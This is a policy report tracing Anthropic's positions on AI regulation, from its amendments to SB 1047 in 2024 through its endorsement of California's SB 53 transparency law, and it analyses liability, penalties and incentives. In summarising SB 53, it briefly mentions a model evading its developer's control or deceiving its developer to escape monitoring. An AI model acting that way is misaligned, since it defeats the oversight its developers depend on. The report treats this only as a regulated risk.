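# Anthropic's public positions on AI regulation, from SB 1047 to 2026

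## SB 1047 and Anthropic's request for amendments, July 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic sells access to Claude and also warns of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI model causes or enables mass casualties or very large damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

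Since July 2024, Anthropic has written letters and posts about how governments should regulate frontier models. The earliest concerned SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Later ones supported transparency laws, and by 2026 the company was asking for mandatory testing. Its position in July 2024 was more hands-off. It wanted the state to let developers choose their own precautions and to hold them liable if poor precautions contributed to a disaster.

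### The Responsible Scaling Policy

That position grew out of Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose first version made a set of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2023). If tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, the company must have stricter safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

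Anthropic placed its 2023 models at level 2. They could sometimes supply information relevant to a bioweapon, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and hold back release until experts trying to misuse the model found no risk of catastrophe. The company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It left level 4 to be defined before it trained a level 3 model.

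Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary, so no regulator could enforce it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. SB 1047 would have made something like them compulsory.

### How the bill worked

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. Anthropic requested amendments to the version of 3 July.

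The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. No existing model qualified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations.

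Under SB 1047, "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a model with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing these risks. The developer chose the plan's contents, but the plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, name the tests that would show this, and describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained, and had to report safety incidents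 within 72 hours. Each year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 an outside auditor would check it.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications, issue guidance and standards, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Developers would have to "consider" its guidance. From 2027, the division could change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million floor.

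The Attorney General could sue over a breach of any provision. For violations from 2026 on, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million floor, those penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only after it had caused harm or when it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines required neither, so a developer could owe one for an inadequate SSP even if nothing had gone wrong. This pre-harm enforcement became the centre of Anthropic's disagreement with the bill.

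### What Anthropic asked for

In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it with amendments. The company agreed with much of the bill's reasoning, including that catastrophic capabilities were likely in the near future and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage them. It also endorsed the bill's "safety core", under which frontier developers should have an SSP-like plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work.

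Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions were effective, and that suing companies over the wrong ones would create burdensome or useless compliance work. It also objected to the new Frontier Model Division and its powers. It considered the division's mandate broad and vague, and warned that officials with no firsthand experience of building frontier models might harm startups and independent developers through their opinions or politics. Finally, it objected to provisions with little bearing on catastrophe, such as rules on pricing and identity checks on cloud customers.

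In place of pre-harm enforcement Anthropic proposed a deterrence approach:

1. A developer whose model costs more than $100 million to train must publish an SSP, but the state does not prescribe what is in it.
2. Before any harm, the state enforces only honesty and transparency: the developer must publish the SSP and must not misrepresent whether it is following it.
3. If a catastrophe happens, and an SSP that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else used the model to do the damage.

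If a criminal group used a model to attack a power grid and did $2 billion of damage, a court would ask whether the developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) was worse than best practice, and whether the shortfall helped the attack succeed. If other developers routinely tested for this kind of attack and this one had not, the developer would probably have to pay part of the damages.

Anthropic called the third part the core of the proposal and defended it by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, no court holds the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them. This was a substantial concession from a company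 that would itself be a defendant. However, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable, regardless of the size of the disaster.

The detailed requests covered most of the bill:

| Subject | Bill as of 3 July | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits before harm | Over a breach of any provision | Only for failing to write, publish or follow an SSP, for materially false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk |
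| Frontier Model Division | New office issues guidance and standards | No such office; an existing agency may raise the thresholds |
| SSP | Developer files it with the Division | Developer publishes a redacted version and keeps a copy for five years |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Fine-tuned model counts as new | From 3 × 10^25 operations | From $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
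| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors, and to warnings about dangerous models even where no one has broken a law | Direct employees only, on false statements or breaches of the SSP |
| Most severe remedy | Deletion of the model | Deletion of all but a few highly secured copies |
| Cloud customer checks, uniform pricing | Required | Removed |

The first row goes further than the three-part summary. A developer that published a good SSP and then ignored it would still face a lawsuit, and the state could still act against an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic said a 72-hour deadline for incident reports was more likely to distract the people handling an incident than to help them. Its promise to support the bill applied only if the legislature made all of these changes.

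### Would deterrence have worked?

Anthropic's amendments would have removed the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe. The July text let the Attorney General sue a developer over a grossly inadequate testing plan before any harm occurred, while Anthropic's version would have allowed a weak plan as long as the developer was honest about it.

It is hard to say how much protection this would have removed. The Frontier Model Division did not exist yet, and nobody knew whether it could tell a bad plan from a merely unusual one. But the courts would not obviously have done better, since inexperience is at least as good a reason to distrust a judge and jury, who would also have ruled only after the damage was done. The exception for imminent risks would have helped only if the state learned of the risk in time, and the narrower whistleblower clause made that less likely. The amended bill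 would not have protected an employee who told the Attorney General that they thought a model was dangerous if the company was following its own SSP.

A more basic problem is that losses can exceed what a company is able to pay. If a developer worth $5 billion has a model that contributes to $1 billion of damage, it can pay in full, so it has good reason to prevent such an accident. If the damage is $400 billion, the developer goes bankrupt after paying $5 billion, and the victims go without the other $395 billion.

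This distorts the developer's decisions before any disaster happens. If the larger disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $4 billion (1% of $400 billion), but the developer's share is only $50 million (1% of $5 billion). A $100 million precaution that removed the risk entirely would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer twice its expected loss. A richer developer would bear more of the loss, but it would have to be worth at least $400 billion to bear all of it.

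Anthropic had disasters of this size in mind. Its 2023 policy defines a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deterrence would work tolerably near the bill's $500 million threshold but badly for the much larger disasters that motivated the company's own safeguards. Lawsuits might teach developers caution in time if several billion-dollar accidents came well before the first enormous one, but not if the enormous one came first.

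The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Two months before Anthropic's letter, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers should have to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. This would make more money available to pay any judgment. It would also give a more cautious party a say, since a reckless developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it at a price it could afford. The scheme depends on insurers being able to tell good safety practices from bad ones and price coverage accordingly. Weil acknowledged that coverage would still be limited, because no policy covers an unlimited loss. Anthropic's letter did not include an insurance requirement, although Amodei's August letter to the governor mentioned insurance regulation as one possible incentive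 (Anthropic, 2024).

For losses above the ceiling, Weil wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the larger disaster that each one suggested was possible. In a post for the legal research institute LawAI, Weil conceded that this fails if no smaller accidents come first. The remaining option is pre-harm enforcement, which penalises the risk itself, as regulators do when they fine a nuclear plant for unsafe practices that never lead to an accident. The July bill was not an especially good example of this. Weil had criticised an earlier version for tying fines to the cost of training rather than to the danger. A $10 million fine is small compared with a $4 billion expected loss, and less than the $50 million that the developer in the example already expected to pay.

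Anthropic based its case for waiting on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic described such policies as "wet clay" and feared that early rules would lock the industry into poor practices. Later events partly support this concern. When it rewrote the RSP in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, with some models neither clearly above nor clearly below them. A state that had written those thresholds into law in 2024 would have faced the same ambiguity and found the thresholds harder to change.

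But this is mainly an argument against detailed technical standards, and the July bill left most of the detail to developers. It is less convincing as an argument against any power to act on a plainly inadequate plan. By August, Anthropic was also estimating that serious misuse might be one to three years away and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three, so serious misuse could come before the rules.

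### The investors' case against the bill

Anthropic wanted a narrower bill, but many investors thought no bill was needed. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm thought the law should punish bad conduct, not regulate the technology. It argued that regulating developers before they had released anything would depart from how the United States had treated software, push companies out of California and help China catch up. It also thought the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce.

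A prominent complaint about SB 1047 was that it would cover startups. This was partly fair, because the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. Anthropic's proposed $10 million threshold would have added one. But Andreessen Horowitz misread the bill when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The duties applied only to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the computing threshold. The firm also counted at least three existing models as already over the fine-tuning threshold. That threshold measured only the computing power spent on fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered models existed yet.

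Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic shared some objections, including to the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division's wide discretion. They disagreed about whether a developer should be held responsible for what other people do with its model. The firm treated new liability as a reason to reject the bill, while Anthropic wanted the bill to rely mostly on liability.

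## Qualified support and the case for targeted regulation, August to October 2024

On 15 August 2024, about three weeks after Anthropic's July letter, Scott Wiener amended SB 1047. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be roughly halfway between the original and the version it had requested. The table below draws on Anthropic's next letter and on Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

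| Subject of the July request | Result | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Met | No such office; the existing Government Operations Agency takes over three of its duties |
| Perjury clause | Met | No perjury clause |
| Uniform pricing | Met | No pricing rule |
| Liability linked to the SSP | Met | Developers owe "reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the SSP |
| Fine-tuned models | Mostly met | Fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million creates no duties |
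| Penalties before harm | Narrowed | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Cloud customer checks | Not met | Still required |
| Incident reports | Not met | Still due within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Not met | Still broad, with lighter duties for contractors |

The fine-tuning rule did not quite meet the request because it omitted the alternative threshold of 10% of the original model's cost. For a $1 billion model, that threshold would have exempted fine-tuning that cost up to $100 million.

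The July text required developers to give "reasonable assurance" about the model. The "reasonable care" standard that replaced it concerns the developer's conduct, and courts already apply it in most negligence cases. A developer that ran every test a careful company would run but missed a danger nobody had foreseen would meet this standard, though it might have failed the earlier one.

Wiener also limited developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. A developer would be liable only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". The original developer would not be liable if a criminal turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch.

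One part of the bill, its oversight of outside auditors, became stricter. The July text had let the Frontier Model Division issue nonbinding guidance for them. The revised text required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules, and the Attorney General could seek penalties against an auditor who knowingly misstated something important in a report.

### The letter to the governor

On 21 August, before the legislature's final vote, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. In July the company had promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes it requested, so it had compromised too. Amodei offered the letter as a list of pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign the bill.

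Amodei first saw a benefit in requiring every developer of a covered model to have an SSP and be honest about it. Some companies still had no such plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped them from making misleading statements about their tests. He also welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its SSP, the remaining part of Anthropic's deterrence approach. Finally, he expected the bill to push companies to pay for research into which precautions work. In July Anthropic had treated the immaturity of the field mainly as a reason for the state to hold back, but Amodei now argued that it was also a reason to make companies develop the science. He thought they could do all this at a manageable cost.

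Amodei's main doubt was about the audits. The Government Operations Agency could only advise developers on their SSPs, but it could set binding rules for their auditors. Those auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. If the agency advised developers to run a particular bioweapons test and then told auditors to look for it, a developer could still legally skip the test. But its auditor might report a lack of reasonable care, and the developer would have to publish the report, so the agency's advice would work much like a rule. Amodei did not expect this to happen, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to worry about.

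He also worried about injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The Attorney General could no longer fine a developer for a weak SSP before any harm or imminent risk, but could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill. Amodei called this a "vector for overreach". Calvin thought the danger was limited because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

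Nobody can settle that disagreement, because no court ever applied the bill. But if Amodei was right about how broad the power was, that breadth was also a reason to prefer the amended bill to Anthropic's own version. The amended bill would have let the state challenge a weak but honestly described SSP before a catastrophe was imminent, even if the state could not collect a fine.

Amodei wrote that once developers knew which precautions worked, prescriptive rules could make more sense, as they do in mature industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing. He estimated that this would take two to three years, or until August 2026 at the earliest.

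### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and said that companies and engineers might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was exaggerating only slightly. Kwon did mention the SSPs and the board that would oversee the agency's work, but he objected to a state running them rather than to their design, and Wiener could not have met that objection by amending the bill.

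Google and Meta had objected before the August amendments. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required and that it placed unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* (2024). Google thought the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta's point about benchmarks was close to Anthropic's point that the field was immature, but Meta argued that tests shouldn't be required because they didn't exist yet, while Anthropic thought liability would encourage companies to develop them.

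Business groups still opposed the bill after the amendments. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". These complaints fit the July text better than the August one, which required only reasonable care. The Chamber's objection to the customer checks was fair, and Anthropic shared it. The technology trade association NetChoice called the harms theoretical in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but Anthropic's warning was about the models of the next one to three years, and a law passed only after the first case could not prevent that case.

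Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. In another letter four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems.

The bill also had prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Hinton called it a "very sensible approach" in a press release from Wiener's office. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, also supported it. He told reporters that he had seen OpenAI break its own safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an early model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He did not trust companies to follow their own rules with so much money and reputation at stake. His example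 supports requiring companies to follow their SSPs, which Anthropic also wanted, but it is weaker evidence about who should decide what an SSP contains.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to thresholds based on a model's cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

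The objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones implies that the bill covered too little, while the objection that large models doing harmless work should be exempt implies that it covered too much. The first is partly right, since the $100 million floor would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model. But it is a better argument for adding such models later than for regulating none. The second is weaker for the risks the bill addressed, because someone seeking help with a bioweapon would not disclose that purpose. The AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the veto message overstated the burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

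Newsom departed from OpenAI's main argument by writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not mention audits or injunctions, Amodei's two main concerns.

### Amodei's account of the negotiations

Amodei gave his explanation of the bill's failure in December 2026, in a long reply on X to a safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic's record. The Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026) published a full translation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of the large companies disliked it intensely. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large.

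Amodei therefore looked for a compromise. He recalled spending many hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns and studying how regulation had worked in other industries. He sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei believed it had nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He thought further concessions would have left little worth supporting. After the August letter, he also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position.

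Amodei said that both sides attacked Anthropic for its position on SB 1047, and that one investor made an extreme threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Safety advocates also criticised the company, and Amodei thought many of them did not understand the political situation. He argued that by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media, they had unintentionally helped build the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

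The public record partly supports this account. Anthropic wrote two letters, and Wiener adopted many of its requests. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic also drew criticism from the safety side. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a participant in the discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* (2024) found it "particularly concerning" that the company wanted to focus on punishing actual catastrophes. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei had already blamed part of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

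Other parts depend on Amodei's word, since he did not name the investor and there is no public record of the private talks or the telephone call. The claim that the original bill could never have become law is a judgment about something that did not happen. Newsom did not mention any company's position among his reasons for the veto, although a governor would be unlikely to disclose that kind of influence. Musk's support also counts against the theory that one neutral company would have been enough, since he owned xAI, which was building its own large models. Amodei could answer that xAI was not yet large enough to count.

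Two details fit his account less well. First, Anthropic did not present its July requests at the time as even partly a bid to bring in other companies. It defended them as better policy for an immature field, although the two motives are compatible. Second, if the talks nearly succeeded, OpenAI's public position did not reflect that. Six days after the amendments, OpenAI still objected in principle to state regulation of frontier models.

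### The case for targeted regulation

A month after the veto, Anthropic set out its position without reference to any particular bill. In *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), it urged governments to act on catastrophic risk within eighteen months. When that period ended in April 2026, California had a transparency law in force, but the United States had no federal law on catastrophic risk.

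Anthropic offered evidence about where capabilities were heading, as Newsom had requested. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts. The UK's AI Safety Institute had found that several models could answer biology and chemistry questions about as well as people with PhDs. Later models have far surpassed these scores.

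The figures show that general skills were improving quickly, but not how close the models were to enabling a catastrophe. Anthropic reported that a frontier model still gave relatively little extra help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons compared with existing software and the internet, though the amount was growing rapidly. It did not explain how it derived the eighteen-month deadline from this evidence. About a year earlier it had warned of real risks within two to three years, and the eighteen months ended in April 2026, near the middle of that range. So the deadline was a rough judgment that governments should have rules ready by the time the danger arrived.

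Anthropic offered its own RSP as a "prototype" for those rules. After a year of using it, the company reported that the policy had led its teams to hire for security and testing before problems appeared, and had turned abstract worries about misuse into specific scenarios that a product team had to address. Anthropic took this as proof that a company could follow such a policy and stay competitive. The evidence is useful, but only about a company that had written its own policy and could change it at will, and a regulator would also have to deal with companies that wanted to do as little as possible.

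Anthropic wanted any law to have three elements, which Amodei had already listed in the August letter.

The first was transparency. Lawmakers and the public had no way to check whether a company was following its safety plan or what its tests had found. In August Amodei had left the mechanism open, but in October Anthropic proposed that companies publish their plans, including the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and a set of risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also proposed that someone be able to verify that these statements were accurate.

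The second was an incentive to make the plans effective. Under transparency rules alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval. For the harder incentives discussed in August, Amodei had suggested liability, insurance regulation, or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. In October, Anthropic suggested that the government might name the threats a plan must address, specify the standards it must meet, or compare companies' plans and hold accountable the companies whose plans were obviously worse than the rest.

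The October post changed Anthropic's position more than it appeared to. In July, the company had relied mainly on liability and had objected to officials judging precautions in advance. The October post did not mention liability by name, and at least two of its suggestions would have required officials to decide what a good plan looked like. Anthropic was "uncertain about the exact mechanism", so these were options rather than demands. That left the hardest part of the problem unresolved and made it difficult to say which bills would satisfy the company, though its reasoning did rule out a law that required only publication.

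The third element was simplicity. Amodei had warned in August that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the cause of preventing catastrophes. Anthropic repeated the warning in October and added that a law should be easy to understand and implement, because complexity makes its effects harder to predict.

Anthropic also answered several objections, including one close to Newsom's, that regulation should target how AI is used rather than the models themselves. It thought this made little sense for chatbots sold as general products, since the same product can write code, summarise a document or help with an attack, but conceded that distinctions by use might work better when a business builds a model into its own product. Anthropic also argued that the underlying model is the easiest thing for a government to track, because it needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. This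 does not answer Newsom's point about small models, however, because a government that tracked only expensive models would miss a cheap one that became dangerous.

Anthropic wanted the law to be neutral on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It said regulators should measure risk and treat open and closed models alike unless tests showed a difference. But it also noted that users can retrain an open-weight model however they like, and said the law should encourage developers to deal with any special risk this creates. In practice, such a rule could burden a company like Meta more, because the developer of an open-weight model can't add a safeguard or cut off a user once people have downloaded it, as the developer of a closed model can.

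Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop. A federal law would apply uniformly and could draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. OpenAI held a similar view but had used it as a reason to reject SB 1047, whereas Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time and wanted to pursue both routes at once. Anthropic added that federal regulation could preempt, or override, state regulation, but did not specify how strong a federal law would have to be to justify this. That question became one of the main disputes in American AI policy from 2025 onwards.

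## Transparency laws and the endorsement of SB 53, 2025

In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. A provision in President Trump's main budget bill would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any regulation aimed specifically at AI. Because the bill could include only budget matters, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

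Dario Amodei opposed this moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June. His main reason was that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard, with narrow state laws until one existed. Amodei later said the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

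Opponents of state regulation thought Amodei was underestimating its drawbacks. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute told Reason that fifty state transparency laws would be a burden, although he supported a national one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the leading state proposals already included audits and in some cases criminal penalties. He thought the real choice was between a federal transparency law and much more intrusive state ones. Both arguments favoured a federal transparency law, which the moratorium did not include.

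### Anthropic's federal proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025, outlined a transparency law for the largest AI developers. They would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, certify that they were following it, and summarise their safety tests when they released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it. Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

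In October 2024, Anthropic listed government standards among the ways to make safety plans effective. By 2025, it thought rigid standards would be "especially counterproductive", because methods for testing models went out of date within months. It thought transparency rules would give lawmakers evidence about whether to go further, and would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary.

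The company also had political reasons to favour a modest law, though the July 2025 proposal gave only the scientific reason. In his December 2026 reply on X, which Phoenix Technology translated, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been mostly on the defensive in 2025 and 2026. He said it had focused on blocking the worst attempts at preemption and getting at least some state laws passed, so that stronger ones could follow.

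When the White House published its AI Action Plan later that month, Anthropic said it would prefer a single national standard. It still opposed any ban on state laws if the federal government failed to act.

### "Trust but verify" in California

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, with principles "rooted in an ethos of trust but verify". Under these principles, companies would keep control of their safety practices, but outsiders would have more ways to check them.

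Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he expanded it into a transparency bill that drew on the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in *SB 53* (2025) adding annual outside audits to carry out the group's recommendation on third-party assessment. The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final bill did not include them.

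### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The cyberattack clause would therefore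 not cover an attack on a power grid in which criminals closely directed the model, however large the damage.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside organisations to test models or audit safety practices. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of them.

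The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of third-party evaluators. Anthropic said in its endorsement that this report was due before deployment, but the law also allows a company to publish it at the same time as the model.

Companies often use models internally before releasing them. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential.

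Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was harmed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

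The law also forbids retaliation against employees with safety responsibilities who warn the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own safety framework.

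### The endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while the legislature was considering it. The company still preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It argued that the bill would require practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed, and that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description was harsh, since SB 1047 had left developers to write their own safety plans.

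The endorsement asked for three improvements:

1. The law should guard against missing powerful models that fall below the computing threshold.
2. Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
3. Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

The law only partly meets the third request. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, but the legislature has to pass them.

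SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024 than either version of SB 1047 was:

| Subject | Anthropic's July 2024 request | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer publishes it; state does not prescribe the contents | Same, but it must address ten subjects |
| Redactions | Allowed, if the developer keeps a full copy for five years | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
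| Penalties before harm | For a missing plan, a breach of it or false statements, and for imminent catastrophic risk | For missing documents or reports, breaches of the plan and false statements |
| New regulator | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Direct employees, on false statements or breaches of the plan | Employees with safety responsibilities, on violations and serious dangers |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Developer shares it if a substandard plan contributed | No provision |

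SB 53's main omission is liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Victims could still sue under existing law, but SB 53 does not link a developer's liability to the quality of its plan.

### Weak incentives for strong plans

In August 2024, Amodei argued that transparency needed to be paired with an incentive for companies to make their plans effective. SB 53 only partly does this. It makes a company's promises enforceable, which improves on voluntary policies, but it does not require the promises to be good.

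A company worried about fines would do best to promise little. If it promises to have outside experts test every model for help with bioweapons and then skips the test once, it could owe up to $1 million. If it promises only to consider such tests where appropriate, it can run none and owe nothing, as long as it does consider them and says so honestly.

Publicity counteracts this to some extent. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks, and a company that materially changes its own must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic argued in October 2024 that public disapproval was not enough.

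The fines are also small. Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the maximum fine for one violation equaled about 75 minutes of sales. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 had allowed fines at least ten times as large.

### The regulatory capture charge

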